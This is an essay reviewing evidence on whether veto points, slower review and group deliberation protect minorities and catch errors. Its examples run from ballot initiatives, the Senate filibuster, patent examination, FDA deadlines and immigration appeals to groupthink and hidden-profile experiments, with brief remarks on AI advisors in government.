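In many American states, citizens can petition to put a proposed law to a popular vote. This process, called an initiative, bypasses the committee review, second-chamber vote and governor's signature that an ordinary bill needs. If those veto points protect minorities, minorities should fare worse under initiatives than under ordinary legislation.

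Gamble (1997), in *Putting Civil-Rights to a Popular Vote*, examined more than three decades of votes on housing and public accommodations for racial minorities, school desegregation, gay rights, English-language laws and AIDS policy. Voters approved over three-quarters of the initiatives that restricted civil rights, but only a third of all initiatives and popular referendums.

The gap is striking, but it doesn't show what legislatures would have done with the same proposals. Campaigners may also spend money on a restrictive measure only when they expect to win. The economist John Matsusaka, whom Hainmueller and Hangartner quote, pointed out that legislatures passed almost all the Jim Crow laws that enforced segregation in the South, and that elected representatives interned Japanese Americans during the Second World War.

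Hajnal, Gerber and Louch (2002), in *Minorities and Direct Legislation*, objected that Gamble and others had looked only at measures aimed at minorities. They used exit polls on 51 California propositions between 1978 and 2000 to estimate how often otherwise similar voters of different races were on the winning side. White voters won 62 percent of the time, and Black, Latino and Asian American voters won 59 or 60 percent of the time. On the issues that minorities called most important, Latinos won 52 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent for white voters.

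White voters made up most of the electorate throughout, but they seldom voted as a bloc. On an average proposition, 39 percent of them voted against the white majority. Members of an ethnic minority are therefore usually in the majority on a given question, and they don't need a veto when they are.

The results were very different on the few measures that targeted minorities directly. Hajnal and colleagues found 8 such measures among 128 initiatives and referendums since 1970, and had polling on 6 of them. On those 6, Latino voters had a 40 percent chance of being on the winning side, compared with 71 percent for white voters. One was Proposition 187 of 1994, which barred unauthorised immigrants from most public services. It won support from 63 percent of white voters and 23 percent of Latino voters.

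The rarity of such measures is somewhat reassuring, but less so than Hajnal and colleagues suggest, because counting wins gives a bond issue the same weight as a law that takes children out of school. Someone who wins nine minor votes but loses a tenth on whether her family can see a doctor has not been well served by the system.

Later researchers tried to supply the missing comparison with legislatures. *Bypassing the Representational Filter?* (2011) covers anti-minority proposals in all 50 states from 1995 to 2004, including ballot measures and ordinary bills. States with direct democracy were more likely to pass them. But these states differ from the rest in other ways, and initiatives are much less common in the South. Earlier studies had also reached conflicting results, according to the paper. The Swiss study is stronger evidence because it follows the same places through a change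 they did not choose.

Public debate about a minority's rights can harm that minority. In an analysis of the 2004 elections published by LSE (2013), a religious person's predicted chance of becoming more hostile to gay people was 11 percent in states without a measure against same-sex marriage and 29 percent in states with a campaign over one. These states may have differed before the campaigns. But if the effect is real, a long, open debate harms the minority even if they win the vote.

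### The filibuster

The United States Senate offers the clearest case of a minority using a veto against a weaker minority. A filibuster is an attempt to stop a bill by prolonging debate so that no vote takes place. Until 1917, the Senate had no rule for cutting off debate. It then adopted one, called cloture, but this required a two-thirds majority, so a minority could still block a bill. The Senate invoked cloture only five times over the next four decades, according to its own history. Cloture now requires 60 votes out of 100.

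Southern senators used the filibuster to protect white rule. George White, then the only African American in Congress, introduced the first anti-lynching bill in 1900. In 1922 a filibuster defeated the Dyer anti-lynching bill. The Washington Post's *For 100 years the filibuster has been used to deny Black rights* (2021) describes it as the first civil rights bill that the modern filibuster defeated. Senator Richard Russell of Georgia held the floor against another anti-lynching bill for six days in 1935. Facing South's *Confronting the anti-civil rights filibuster* (2021) recounts that he said he would sacrifice as much as any man in his state "to preserve and insure white supremacy". A third filibuster, in 1938, lasted 30 days.

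Members of Congress introduced more than 240 anti-lynching bills before one passed in 2022, with a House vote of 422 to 3. Good Authority's *Congress finally passed a federal anti-lynching bill after 120 years of failure* says a powerful Senate minority was usually to blame for the earlier defeats.

Political scientist Sarah Binder, quoted by Common Dreams (2022), identified 30 measures that the filibuster killed between 1917 and 1994. Half concerned civil rights, including bills against lynching, poll taxes and housing discrimination. PolitiFact notes that no official tally exists, so the exact share depends on which bills one counts. Any such list also leaves out bills that nobody introduced because a filibuster seemed certain. Some of those might have harmed minorities, so the list cannot show whether the filibuster helped or harmed them overall.

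The filibuster was not always the only obstacle to civil rights bills. The political scientist Gregory Koger told PolitiFact that after a bill to protect Black voting rights died in a filibuster in 1891, Republicans found that northern interest in civil rights was low. President Franklin Roosevelt refused to back an anti-lynching law, saying that southern senators would retaliate against his economic programme. Becky Little, writing for History, doubts this explanation because those senators were already filibustering parts of the programme. If Roosevelt was sincere, the senators' power to block legislation was also stopping bills that never came close to a vote.

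Opponents of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 filibustered for a record 60 working days before two-thirds of the Senate voted to end the debate and the bill passed. That filibuster delayed the bill by two or three months. Filibusters blocked anti-lynching bills for decades because supporters could not get the two-thirds vote needed to end debate.

White southerners were a national minority and would have lost many of these votes under simple majority rule, so the filibuster did protect a minority in the sense relevant here. But that minority already had senators, while southern states kept many Black citizens from voting.

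### Veto players and inequality

Stepan and Linz (2011) also blame the number of American veto players for economic inequality. In *Comparative Perspectives on Inequality and the Quality of Democracy*, they counted the elected veto players in 23 long-standing democracies. Just over half the countries had one, most of the rest had two, and Switzerland and Australia had three. Only the United States had four: the House, the Senate, the president, and the states, three-quarters of which must approve any constitutional amendment. In extracts published by The American Prospect, they argue that countries with more veto players have more inequality, and that the extra veto players delayed the introduction of welfare programmes in Switzerland and Australia.

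The argument is plausible because redistribution needs new laws, and each veto player gives wealthy opponents another chance to block them. But the statistics support it only weakly. The pattern at the top of the scale rests on the only three countries with more than two veto players. Counting veto players also ignores whether they want different things, which Tsebelis considers essential. In addition, the states have no vote on ordinary tax or welfare bills.

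The number of veto players also cannot explain why American inequality rose after 1968. Stepan and Linz report that inequality reached its lowest recorded level that year, with a Gini index of 0.388 (where 0 is perfect equality). The United States already had the same four veto players. Their number might, however, explain why Congress did little to offset the later rise.

Henry Farrell, the political scientist who presented the extracts, added that Stepan and Linz neglect research on how public opinion relates to unequal outcomes. He also noted that the Swiss and Australian delays involved referendums, which differ from the vetoes of a senate or president. Even if Stepan and Linz are right, the people who lose from blocked redistribution may be a majority. Their work therefore supports the charge that vetoes protect privilege, but it is weaker evidence about how vetoes affect minorities.

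### New harms and existing ones

A veto helps a minority threatened by a new law if the minority holds the veto or the holder has a duty to defend the minority. Latino voters in California could not stop Proposition 187 at the polls, but a court overturned it after it passed. A supermajority requirement might have stopped it sooner. But Hajnal and Louch point out in *Are There Winners and Losers?* that the same requirement would make it harder for minorities to pass their own initiatives.

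Research on gay rights suggests that blocking hostile laws and passing protective ones are separate tasks. Pappas, Mendez and Herrick (2009) studied state bans on same-sex marriage and hate crime laws. Features of government that gave the public more control advanced the policies against gay people but had little effect on the policies that protected them. Longer terms for state senators were associated with more of both kinds of policy, although Madison would have expected them to have a calming effect. Insulating politicians from voters may make some hostile laws less likely without making protective ones easier to pass.

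As Rae objected, the power to veto ending an existing harm helps whoever benefits from that harm. Black southerners faced such a veto until 1964, and so did a qualified applicant for Swiss citizenship whose neighbours could refuse her without giving a reason. The applicant needed a body that could overturn a refusal, and the Civil Rights Act needed enough votes to overcome those blocking it, but neither needed another body that could block change.

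Legislative vetoes therefore tend to favour minorities with seats and organisation, such as southern senators or wealthy opponents of a tax. A small, unpopular group without representatives does better when decision-makers must give reasons and a court enforces that duty, because one person with a good case can bring a challenge. That person still needs a law that recognises the wrong and the means to appeal. A unanimity rule in a small group helps whoever is outnumbered there, including people who have plenty of power elsewhere.

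On this evidence, one AI advisor would harm weak minorities most if it took over the review of refusals. A court may still be able to strike down rules that a cabinet uses AI to adopt faster. But if the same system recommends a refusal, drafts the reasons and then advises the appeal body, the applicant may get the same judgment again on appeal.

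## Does taking longer catch more errors?

Adding a second reviewer is one way to catch mistakes, and giving the first reviewer more time is another. Sah and Stiglitz's model leaves out the effect of time because it assumes that reviewers make errors at the same rate however long they take. Ordinary records are a poor guide to whether extra time helps, since difficult cases usually take longer. Downing and colleagues followed 222 new treatments that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved between 2001 and 2010. Their abstract, reproduced in PCOM Library's *Many Drugs Face Safety Issues After FDA Approval*, reports that treatments the agency reviewed in under 200 days had later safety problems at less than half the rate of the others. The quick approvals were presumably the easy cases, so this result doesn't show that faster review is safer.

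The American patent system offers a better test because some examiners get less time for reasons unrelated to the application they are reviewing.

### Patent examiners

A patent application can spend years at the US Patent Office, but an examiner works on it for 19 hours on average. In that time she reads it, searches for earlier inventions that resemble it, writes up her objections and answers the applicant's lawyer. The time she gets per application depends on the technology and her pay grade, and each promotion cuts it by 10 to 15 percent. An examiner who climbs from grade 7 to grade 14 ends up with about half the time she started with.

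Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, used this schedule to isolate the effect of time. They followed individual examiners through more than a million applications disposed of between 2002 and 2012, and compared each examiner with her own earlier record. Supervisors assign applications within a technical group roughly at random, so a promoted examiner does not start receiving better inventions. Some promotions and raises leave the hours unchanged, which helps separate the effect of losing time from the other effects of a promotion or raise. Examiners also reach each grade after different numbers of years, so Frakes and Wasserman could distinguish the effect of lost time from that of added experience.

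When patent examiners' time per application fell by about half, the share of applications they granted rose by as much as 10 to 19 percentage points, from roughly two-thirds. They also searched less for earlier inventions and raised fewer objections that an invention was obvious. Those objections take the longest because the examiner has to use several older documents to show that any competent engineer could have combined them. Experience doesn't explain the rise, since in one set of estimates grant rates fell gradually as examiners gained years of service and jumped at the promotions that cut their time per application.

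More grants do not necessarily mean more mistakes, since examiners with plenty of time might reject too many applications. Frakes and Wasserman checked whether the same inventors also won patents in Europe and Japan, where the patent offices apply similar standards but spend more on each application. Inventors granted US patents after the promotions that cut examiners' time per application were less likely to win patents abroad. Foreign offices make mistakes too, but there is no obvious reason for those mistakes to depend on an American examiner's pay grade.

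Frakes and Wasserman found that a few more hours would make a difference. A critic quoted in IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out ‘Bad Patents’* (2019) objected that nobody could expect perfection for the $10,000 to $20,000 a patent costs. That may be true, but the finding does not depend on perfection being affordable. Frakes and Wasserman proposed giving examiners more time, particularly senior ones. According to The Hamilton Project (2023), they also wanted to limit repeat applications, which let a rejected applicant start again.

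Hurried examiners grant too many patents, rather than making more mistakes of both kinds, because the law requires them to grant a patent unless they can explain why the application fails. Granting a patent takes almost no evidence, so an examiner who runs out of time to gather evidence for a rejection grants it. If applicants had to prove their case instead, the same lack of time would probably lead to too many refusals.

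### Drugs approved just before a deadline

The FDA had no time limits on new drug reviews until 1992, when Congress let it charge drug companies fees on the condition that it meet deadlines. From 1997 the agency had six months to review priority drugs, which offer a significant advance on existing treatments, and ten months to review most others. It had to meet the deadline for 90% of drugs or risk losing tens of millions of dollars in fees that paid for staff.

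In 2008, Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that drugs approved shortly before the FDA's review deadlines were more likely to have safety problems later. KFF Health News covered the finding in *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines*. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) used a longer run of data and showed that the deadlines changed when the FDA acted. Once the six-month limit applied, a priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth. Before 1992, approvals had been slow in the sixth month.

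They then took 337 drugs and compared those approved in the last two months before a deadline with the rest. The odds that a drug would later need a new black-box warning, the most serious kind on an American drug label, were 3.3 times as high for the deadline group. The odds of withdrawal for safety reasons were 6.9 times as high, but withdrawals are rare and the standard error implies a 95 percent range from about 1.5 to 32, so the size of the effect on withdrawals is very uncertain.

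This comparison is also less reliable than the one for patents, because the timing of a drug's approval relative to its deadline isn't random. Reviewers may approve a straightforward drug early and debate a doubtful one until the deadline. Carpenter and colleagues controlled for the disease, priority status, the company's record and how many drugs already treated the condition, but those measures can't capture every concern a reviewer had.

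FDA officials Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli disputed the result in *Time Enough for Safety*, arguing that the 2012 analysis contained clear data errors and left out obvious alternative explanations. After correcting for both, they found the link "neither robust nor statistically significant". Their criticism is serious because there are so few withdrawals that reclassifying a handful of drugs can change the answer. It does not establish that deadlines are harmless, though, and Downing's team later found 1.9 times the rate of safety problems among treatments approved close to a deadline. The association has therefore appeared in more than one dataset, but it could still be explained by harder drugs taking longer.

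There is less evidence that the faster system as a whole made drugs more dangerous. *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety*, by Begosh, Goldsmith and colleagues, found no significant difference in the rate of black-box warnings between drugs approved before and after the 1992 law. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News. But the staff of the FDA's drug centre more than doubled between 1981 and 2005, so a drug could spend fewer months at the agency without getting fewer hours of staff attention.

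The difficulty of the drug should matter less when drugs are compared by approval date. In *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020) found that regulators in the United States, Europe and East Asia approved almost 19 percent of drugs in December, more than twice the average for other months. The researchers knew of no country that formally judged its regulators on year-end output, and suggest that reviewers wanted to finish pending work before the year ended. Drugs approved in December had about 20 percent more reported adverse effects than other drugs for the same disease approved in the same year. The estimate was statistically clearer for Europe than for the United States. American approvals also rose in the week before Thanksgiving, and the drugs approved that week had more reported adverse effects. Europe, which has no such holiday, showed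 neither increase.

Drugs approved in December were no more novel than others, and adjusting for how widely American patients used them did not change the result. Cohen and colleagues also checked whether companies timed risky applications to fall due in December. Drugs due for a decision that month were no more dangerous than the rest. This rules out the companies' timing as an explanation, but it also counts slightly against the theory of rushed reviews, because drugs due in a rushed month should be somewhat more dangerous. The FDA may have decided many of those applications in other months.

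Cohen and colleagues estimate that rushed reviews cause between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year. They get the low figure by multiplying the 77 drugs approved each December in the United States and Europe by about 1,200 adverse reports per ordinary drug, the 20 percent excess in reports for December drugs, and the 7.6 percent of American reports that involve a death. But a report records only a suspicion that the drug caused the harm, so the estimate is a rough indication of scale.

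Carpenter and colleagues suggest that hurried reviewers might skip work at the end of the process, when the FDA consults outside advisers and settles the wording of the label. In a 2003 survey by government inspectors, FDA staff complained of rushing to finish labels and having too little time to consult. Drugs reviewed under the deadlines were less likely than earlier drugs to go before an advisory committee. If this explanation is right, some of the harm came from good drugs with poor instructions, such as an unsafe dose or a missing warning about interactions with other medicines.

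### Faster immigration appeals

In February 2002 the US attorney general, John Ashcroft, proposed speeding up the Board of Immigration Appeals, which reviews immigration judges' decisions on deportation and asylum. A single member would handle most appeals and could uphold the judge's ruling without writing an opinion.

The board began issuing more summary rulings before the rules took effect that September. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Speedier Rate of Deportation Rulings Assailed*, these rulings rose from 9 percent of decisions in February to 38 percent in March and more than half by August. Nearly all of them upheld the judge, and the denial rate rose at the same time. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, reports in *U.S. Asylum System* (2008) that decisions in favour of asylum seekers were more than 50 percent lower in the four years after the change than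 in the four years before.

The Department of Justice defended the reform, noting that the board's pending cases fell from 56,000 in August 2002 to about 28,000 by January 2006 and that feedback from several federal courts indicated no significant change in the rate at which judges overturned the board. But appeals to the federal courts rose from about 125 a month to between 1,000 and 1,200, according to the department's own figures in ABA Journal's *Asylum Logjam*. At a constant reversal rate, the courts would have been overturning at least eight times as many of the board's decisions. If the additional appeals had mostly been hopeless attempts to postpone deportation, the rate should have fallen.

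The board saved time, but it also made more work for the courts, where finding mistakes is expensive. Immigrants who could not pay a lawyer to take their cases to court got no further review.

It is hard to tell how much of this was due to speed. The reform also reduced the number of people who read a file, removed the need to give reasons and cut the board from 23 members to 11. One former member complained that Ashcroft had got rid of the liberals. Changes in membership can't explain the rise in denials in the spring, before the rules took effect, although members who feared for their jobs may already have been ruling with Ashcroft in mind.

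The change is in the direction one would expect from the patent study. A board member could uphold a deportation in one line, but had to explain overturning it. When short of time, patent examiners tended to approve applications and the board tended to reject appeals, in both cases the decision that needed less justification. Drug regulators had a similar reason to lean towards approval, since the public counts approvals and seldom learns what a rejected drug would have done. A faster process is therefore most dangerous for people who lose when the reviewer does nothing, such as asylum seekers. The same haste benefits patent applicants but harms competitors and customers, who take no part in the decision.

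### What waiting costs

Patients can also die while a useful drug is under review. Suppose a drug would save 100 lives a month but might have a hidden flaw that would kill 5,000 people before anyone noticed. Another month of review is worthwhile only if it has at least a 2 percent chance of finding such a flaw. For a drug that would save 5 lives a month, a 0.1 percent chance is enough. This is a good reason to review important drugs faster, as the FDA does, even though it means accepting more mistakes with them.

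Cohen and colleagues accept that a looser review could do more good than harm if regulators are generally too cautious, but they add that nobody would choose to be less cautious only in December. One of their suggestions is to look again in January at drugs approved in the year-end rush, which would delay patients' access by a few weeks.

Patients have been on both sides of this argument. People with AIDS campaigned for faster access to drugs, but Carpenter and colleagues quote an activist who later regretted the result. "We have arrived in hell," the activist said, complaining of toxic drugs with little proof that they worked. Carpenter and colleagues still allow that the deadlines may have done more good than harm.

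Pressure for faster decisions continues. *Blocking Breakthroughs* (2026), a report by the advocacy group Taxpayers Protection Alliance, argues that the FDA has become much more restrictive over the past decade and more likely to reject applications. A higher rejection rate could result from excessive caution or from weaker applications. To tell which, one would need to know how the rejected drugs turned out.

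Delay in drug review has a purpose that most people accept. The law professor Nicholas Bagley doubts that this is true of much of the procedure American agencies have to follow. In *The Procedure Fetish* (2019), he argues that lawyers defend procedural rules as a source of legitimacy and a protection against capture, meaning control of an agency by the interests it regulates. He thinks both benefits are overstated, and that the rules can make agencies less legitimate and easier to capture. An agency that takes ten years to restrict a dangerous chemical does not look legitimate to the workers breathing it. Each additional stage also gives the manufacturer another chance to submit studies, lobby and sue, and the workers are unlikely to match its budget.

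Bagley's best evidence is political. In a blog post also called *The Procedure Fetish*, he observes that Republican politicians have promoted bills that impose more procedure on agencies because they know this will make it harder for agencies to act. People who want protective regulation would be unlikely to support those bills, yet many of Bagley's friends on the left share the faith in procedure behind them. His article makes an argument about American administrative law and does not measure error rates, so it can't show that the procedures catch too few mistakes to be worthwhile.

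The immigration appeals are difficult to reconcile with a general attack on procedure, because the people who needed the slower process were individuals facing deportation and the organised party was the government. Read fairly, Bagley would keep that kind of review and drop a fourth round of comments on a chemical that has already been widely studied. Delay harms immigrants too, since someone with a strong asylum claim waits through the backlog without knowing whether she can stay.

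### What an AI could do in minutes

A drug application can run to more than 100,000 pages. If hurried reviewers make mistakes because they can't read and search enough, an AI system that does both in minutes could reduce those mistakes and save time. Patents look like the most promising case. Examiners with more time would spend most of it searching older documents and working out how they fit together, and an AI system could do much of that before the examiner opens the file. Researchers could test this on applications that hurried American examiners granted but the European and Japanese offices refused.

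The benefit would depend on how much time the Patent Office gave examiners. It already gives senior examiners fewer hours, presumably because it expects them to work faster, and it could do the same to examiners with AI. If it halved their hours again, they might have better search results but too little time to think about them. A government that judges its officials on speed, as the UAE says it will, would be tempted to make similar cuts.

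Some errors would remain however fast or carefully anyone read. Schick, Miller and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals*, found that most of the easily measured information in the FDA's files did not predict which drugs would later need a boxed warning or be withdrawn for safety reasons. They concluded that such problems may be unavoidable with current review data, but they were FDA staff defending their own process, and an expert might notice things that are hard to quantify. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* (2026) also suggests that some dangers become visible only in use. It covers 52 cancer drugs that the agency approved on early evidence between 2011 and 2020. Of these, 36 later had some safety action, usually a new warning, and 2 left the market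 for safety reasons. The first action typically came 2.2 years after approval. The study has no comparison group, so it can't show that early approval caused the problems, but another month with the original file would probably not have revealed many of them.

A delay helps catch dangers of that kind by allowing time for new information to arrive. A trial may finish, or an outside adviser may ask about a dose that the company never tested. In the housing example, a committee that spent two months rereading the same databases would know no more about rural addresses than an AI that approved the rule in five minutes, unless the regional officer had a chance to speak. The ministry could publish the AI's analysis on the first day and still wait for people to respond.

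## How often do human groups catch their own mistakes?

A group member who knows about a problem can prevent a mistake only if she speaks up and her colleagues take her seriously. Groups often fail at one or the other, so it would be unfair to compare an AI advisor with an ideal committee that pools everything its members know. It is hard to say how often real cabinets and boards correct themselves, because mistakes that colleagues catch informally leave no record. The best evidence comes from histories of famous failures and from experiments in which the researchers know the right answer.

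### Groupthink

In April 1961, about 1,400 Cuban exiles landed at the Bay of Pigs under a Central Intelligence Agency plan to overthrow Fidel Castro, whose forces defeated them within three days. President Kennedy and a group of very able advisers had approved the plan. Janis noted in *Group think* that they had wrongly assumed they could keep American responsibility for the invasion secret.

Janis thought the advisers had cared more about agreeing than about testing the plan. He expected this in cohesive groups that had little contact with outsiders, a leader who pushed a favourite option and no methodical way of comparing alternatives. He later listed stress, low self-esteem and similarity among members as further causes.

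Irving Janis listed eight symptoms of groupthink. Members feel invulnerable and assume their cause is moral. They explain away warnings and stereotype their opponents. They keep doubts to themselves, mistake silence for agreement and pressure anyone who objects. Self-appointed "mindguards" keep unwelcome information from the group. Such a group considers few options and makes no plan for failure.

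Janis contrasted this with the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when many of the same advisers spent days comparing responses to the Soviet missiles and settled on a naval blockade. Kennedy had changed the procedure by staying away from some meetings, bringing in outside experts and having the advisers work in smaller groups. Since the advisers were largely the same, the contrast suggests that procedure made the difference.

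The contrast between the Bay of Pigs and the missile crisis is less clear than it looks. *Alive and Well after 25 Years* (Esser, 1998) reviews a reanalysis by Clark McCauley, who argued that the missile crisis involved two decisions. The advisers agreed quickly on a tough military response, which McCauley considered groupthink, and debated carefully only what form it should take. By his count, five of eight supposed causes of groupthink were present at the Bay of Pigs, and five were also present when the advisers carefully chose a blockade.

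McCauley also separated groups whose members hide their doubts from groups whose members have none. He put the Bay of Pigs and the escalation in Vietnam in the first category and four other decisions in the second. A secret ballot might reveal hidden doubts, but when members have no doubts, the group needs an outsider to raise them.

In 1992, Philip Tetlock and colleagues tested the theory of groupthink on ten historical decisions. They rated how well a standard set of statements about group behaviour fitted historians' accounts of each decision, then compared the ratings with ideal profiles of groupthink and careful decision-making. The results matched Janis's classification of his seven original cases. However, the failed attempt to rescue American hostages from Iran in 1980 did not fit the groupthink pattern, so a careful group can still make a decision that ends badly.

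In the same study, faults in a group's structure and procedures strongly predicted pressure to agree, while cohesion and a stressful situation did not. But historians know how each case turned out, so they may remember a failed group as more closed-minded than it was.

Laboratory studies avoid this problem, and the 11 that Esser reviews also give little support to the idea that cohesion causes groupthink. One found more self-censorship in non-cohesive groups. The evidence about leaders is more consistent. Groups with directive leaders usually discussed fewer facts or solutions, and in one experiment members accepted the leader's solution while privately agreeing with it less. Groups whose members expected to answer for the decision found it harder to agree and took fewer risks. Hainmueller and Hangartner think something similar happened when Swiss councils had to give reasons.

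In one experiment, Kameda and Sugimori found that groups made poorer decisions when they needed unanimity than when a majority was enough, which complicates the case for vetoes. Karpowitz and colleagues found that requiring unanimity helped outnumbered women speak, but more equal participation does not guarantee a better answer.

Groupthink became famous although researchers had done little of this testing on it. Turner and Pratkanis, in *Twenty Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research*, call its range "breathtaking", and Aldag and Fuller, in *Beyond Fiasco*, object that Janis based it on a small and restricted sample of cases. The parts of the theory about directive leaders and poor procedures have held up best. Cohesion may matter in special conditions. In Turner's experiments, cohesive groups made poor decisions under threat, but threatened groups made better ones when they had an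 excuse for failing. Esser's list of ten groupthink decisions and five careful ones cannot show how common the problem is, because researchers picked many of the cases for their bad outcomes.

### Hidden profiles

A group can also make mistakes when nobody is under pressure to agree. In a hidden profile, the members together have enough information to find the best option, but each member's own information favors a worse one. The example below is adapted from *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting*.

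Three officials must decide whether mismatched addresses indicate fraud. All three know that some convicted fraudsters had mismatched addresses and that mismatches have risen since last year, both of which suggest fraud. Each official also knows one fact against fraud that the others don't. One knows that a database records plot numbers, another that a city has renamed its streets, and the third that a software update deleted flat numbers. If the facts carry equal weight, each official sees two reasons to suspect fraud and one reason not to. They would vote unanimously for fraud, although together they know three reasons against it and only two for it.

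Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced this kind of experiment in 1985. *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006) reports that 83 percent of groups chose the best option when every member had all the information, but only 18 percent did when the information was divided to create a hidden profile.

Probability is part of the explanation. Suppose each member of a group of three has a 40 percent chance of mentioning any fact she knows, independently of the others. A fact that all three know has a 78 percent chance of coming up (1 − 0.6³), while a fact that only one knows has a 40 percent chance. In a group of eight, the chance rises to 98 percent for a fact everyone knows but stays at 40 percent for a fact only one person knows. Adding members who have read the same material therefore mostly makes the group more likely to discuss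 facts its members already share.

The experiments show a similar pattern. Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 hidden-profile studies in 2012 and found that groups whose information was divided among members were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups in which everyone had all the information. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*, which summarises their results, adds that larger groups have typically talked longer and spent more of the discussion on information everyone already had, without necessarily discussing more of what only one member knew or making better decisions.

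Paying people to choose well does not solve the problem. In *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, Lightle, Kagel and Arkes paid people for choosing the best option and rated every characteristic numerically, so that members had little reason to disagree about what counted as good. The groups still found the best option less often than they would have by guessing.

Sharing all the facts may not be enough either. In *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt gave each participant part of the information, then a written discussion containing all of it. Participants still hardly ever found the best option. People tend to accept facts that favour their first choice and look for faults in the rest. If the housing officer speaks after the minister has made up her mind, the minister may dismiss what she hears.

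Researchers design these tasks to mislead groups, so the failure rates do not apply to ordinary meetings, where the obvious choice is often right. On the other hand, participants in these experiments usually share a goal. Toma and Butera point out in *Hidden Profiles and Concealed Information* that members of real groups often compete as well as cooperate. A finance ministry, for example, may have a reason to withhold an awkward forecast.

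### Disagreement before the discussion

Schulz-Hardt and colleagues tested whether groups do better when their members disagree at the start. Groups of three students chose an airline pilot from four candidates. The best candidate had seven good points and three bad ones, and the others each had four good and six bad. In 19 comparison groups, every student received all the facts. The other students each received a selection that made the best candidate look slightly worse than the rest. The researchers asked these students which candidate they preferred and used their answers to form the groups.

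| Group | Number of groups | Chose the best candidate |
|---|---|---|
| All members preferred the same wrong candidate | 28 | 7% |
| Members disagreed, and all were wrong | 46 | 26% |
| Members disagreed, and one was right | 42 | 62% |
| Every member had all the facts | 19 | 100% |

The second row is the most surprising, because the best candidate won in about a quarter of the groups where nobody had wanted him, a result no vote could have produced. Groups that disagreed talked for 26 minutes on average, compared with 15 for groups that agreed, and mentioned 71 percent of the available facts, compared with 54 percent. One group that agreed exchanged no facts because its members stated their preferences and stopped when they found that they matched.

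The benefit of mistaken dissent is less certain than the benefit of having one member who is right. The difference between 7 and 26 percent is barely statistically significant (p = 0.044), and the researchers could not assign students to groups entirely at random. Stasser and Titus looked for the same benefit in 1985 and found none: 12 percent of groups were correct under conflicting information and 24 percent otherwise. But that comparison was weak because members' actual preferences matched the intended pattern in at most 15 of 57 groups.

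The conditions in the 2006 experiment were also more favorable than those in most meetings. The researchers told the groups with divided information that their members knew different things and that one candidate was clearly the best, a warning few ministers get.

The study also shows why adding votes does not help when everyone has the same misleading impression. In a trial of the materials, only 11 percent of students with partial information preferred the best candidate. If three such students voted independently, that candidate would win a majority about 3 percent of the time. The chances would be even lower in a larger group, because Condorcet's argument for majorities works in reverse when most voters are likely to be wrong.

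### Can a group appoint its own dissenter?

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth doubts that asking someone to argue the other side helps a group as much as a sincere objection does. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) gives her account of an experiment on a compensation case. Each participant favoured a low award and learned that two other people agreed. In some groups, another person argued for a high award. Participants believed either that this was the person's real opinion or that the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The researchers had written the arguments in advance, so they were identical in both conditions.

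Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, report that in an earlier comparison, a devil's advocate mainly led people to defend the view they already had. In their own experiment, which measured the number and quality of solutions people produced, a sincere dissenter did better than a devil's advocate, even when participants knew that the advocate really held the assigned view.

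In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth said that real disagreement stimulates people's own thinking, but that they cannot properly argue with someone who is pretending to disagree. She also said that one person who challenges a unanimous majority frees others to think for themselves, even if the challenger is wrong.

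In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, groups with an assigned devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that discussed the problem freely, and Schulz-Hardt and colleagues cite two reviews that also found benefits. These results are compatible with Nemeth's, because Nemeth compared assigned dissent with sincere dissent, while the other researchers compared it with ordinary discussion. Assigning a critic seems to be better than having none, but worse than having a group member who sincerely disagrees.

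Both kinds of dissent have drawbacks. The groups with a devil's advocate in *Uncovering hidden profiles* had more personal conflict, which could make a good decision harder to carry out. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues warn that sincere dissent can prolong discussions and make members less committed to the group. Sincere dissent also helps only if people express it, and a subordinate who expects the leader to punish disagreement will probably keep quiet.

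### When discussion works

Discussion can improve accuracy a great deal when several groups work separately. Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* with 5,180 people in a Buenos Aires auditorium. Each person first answered eight factual questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. They then formed groups of five to agree on answers to four of the questions, with one minute per question. Finally, everyone answered all eight again alone.

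The main analysis used the 280 groups with complete answers. The average of four group answers had 49 percent less error than the average of all 1,400 members' first answers. Answering a second time without discussion reduced the error by less than 3 percent, so extra thinking time does not explain the gain.

A single group, however, did no better than the average of five separate people. To see why several groups did so much better, it helps to separate the bias that people share from the scatter in their answers. If *n* answers have the same bias and are otherwise independent, the typical error of their average is

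√(bias² + scatter²/*n*).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that individuals guess 30 metres too low on average, with a scatter of 60 metres. The average of five guesses then has a typical error of about 40 metres. Averaging more guesses reduces the scatter but not the bias, so even the average of 1,400 is typically off by about 30 metres. Suppose also that discussion cuts the bias to 10 metres and that group answers have a scatter of 40 metres. One group's answer then has a typical error of about 41 metres, about the same as for five individuals, but averaging the answers of four groups reduces it to about 22 metres.

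The actual data fit this explanation. Groups' answers were less biased than the average of their members' first answers. Discussion made answers more alike within each group but increased the differences between groups, so the groups' errors partly cancelled out when averaged. Averaging the revised answers of people who each came from a different group gave 26 percent less error than averaging those of whole groups. If every group had started from the same mistaken briefing, much of this advantage would probably have disappeared.

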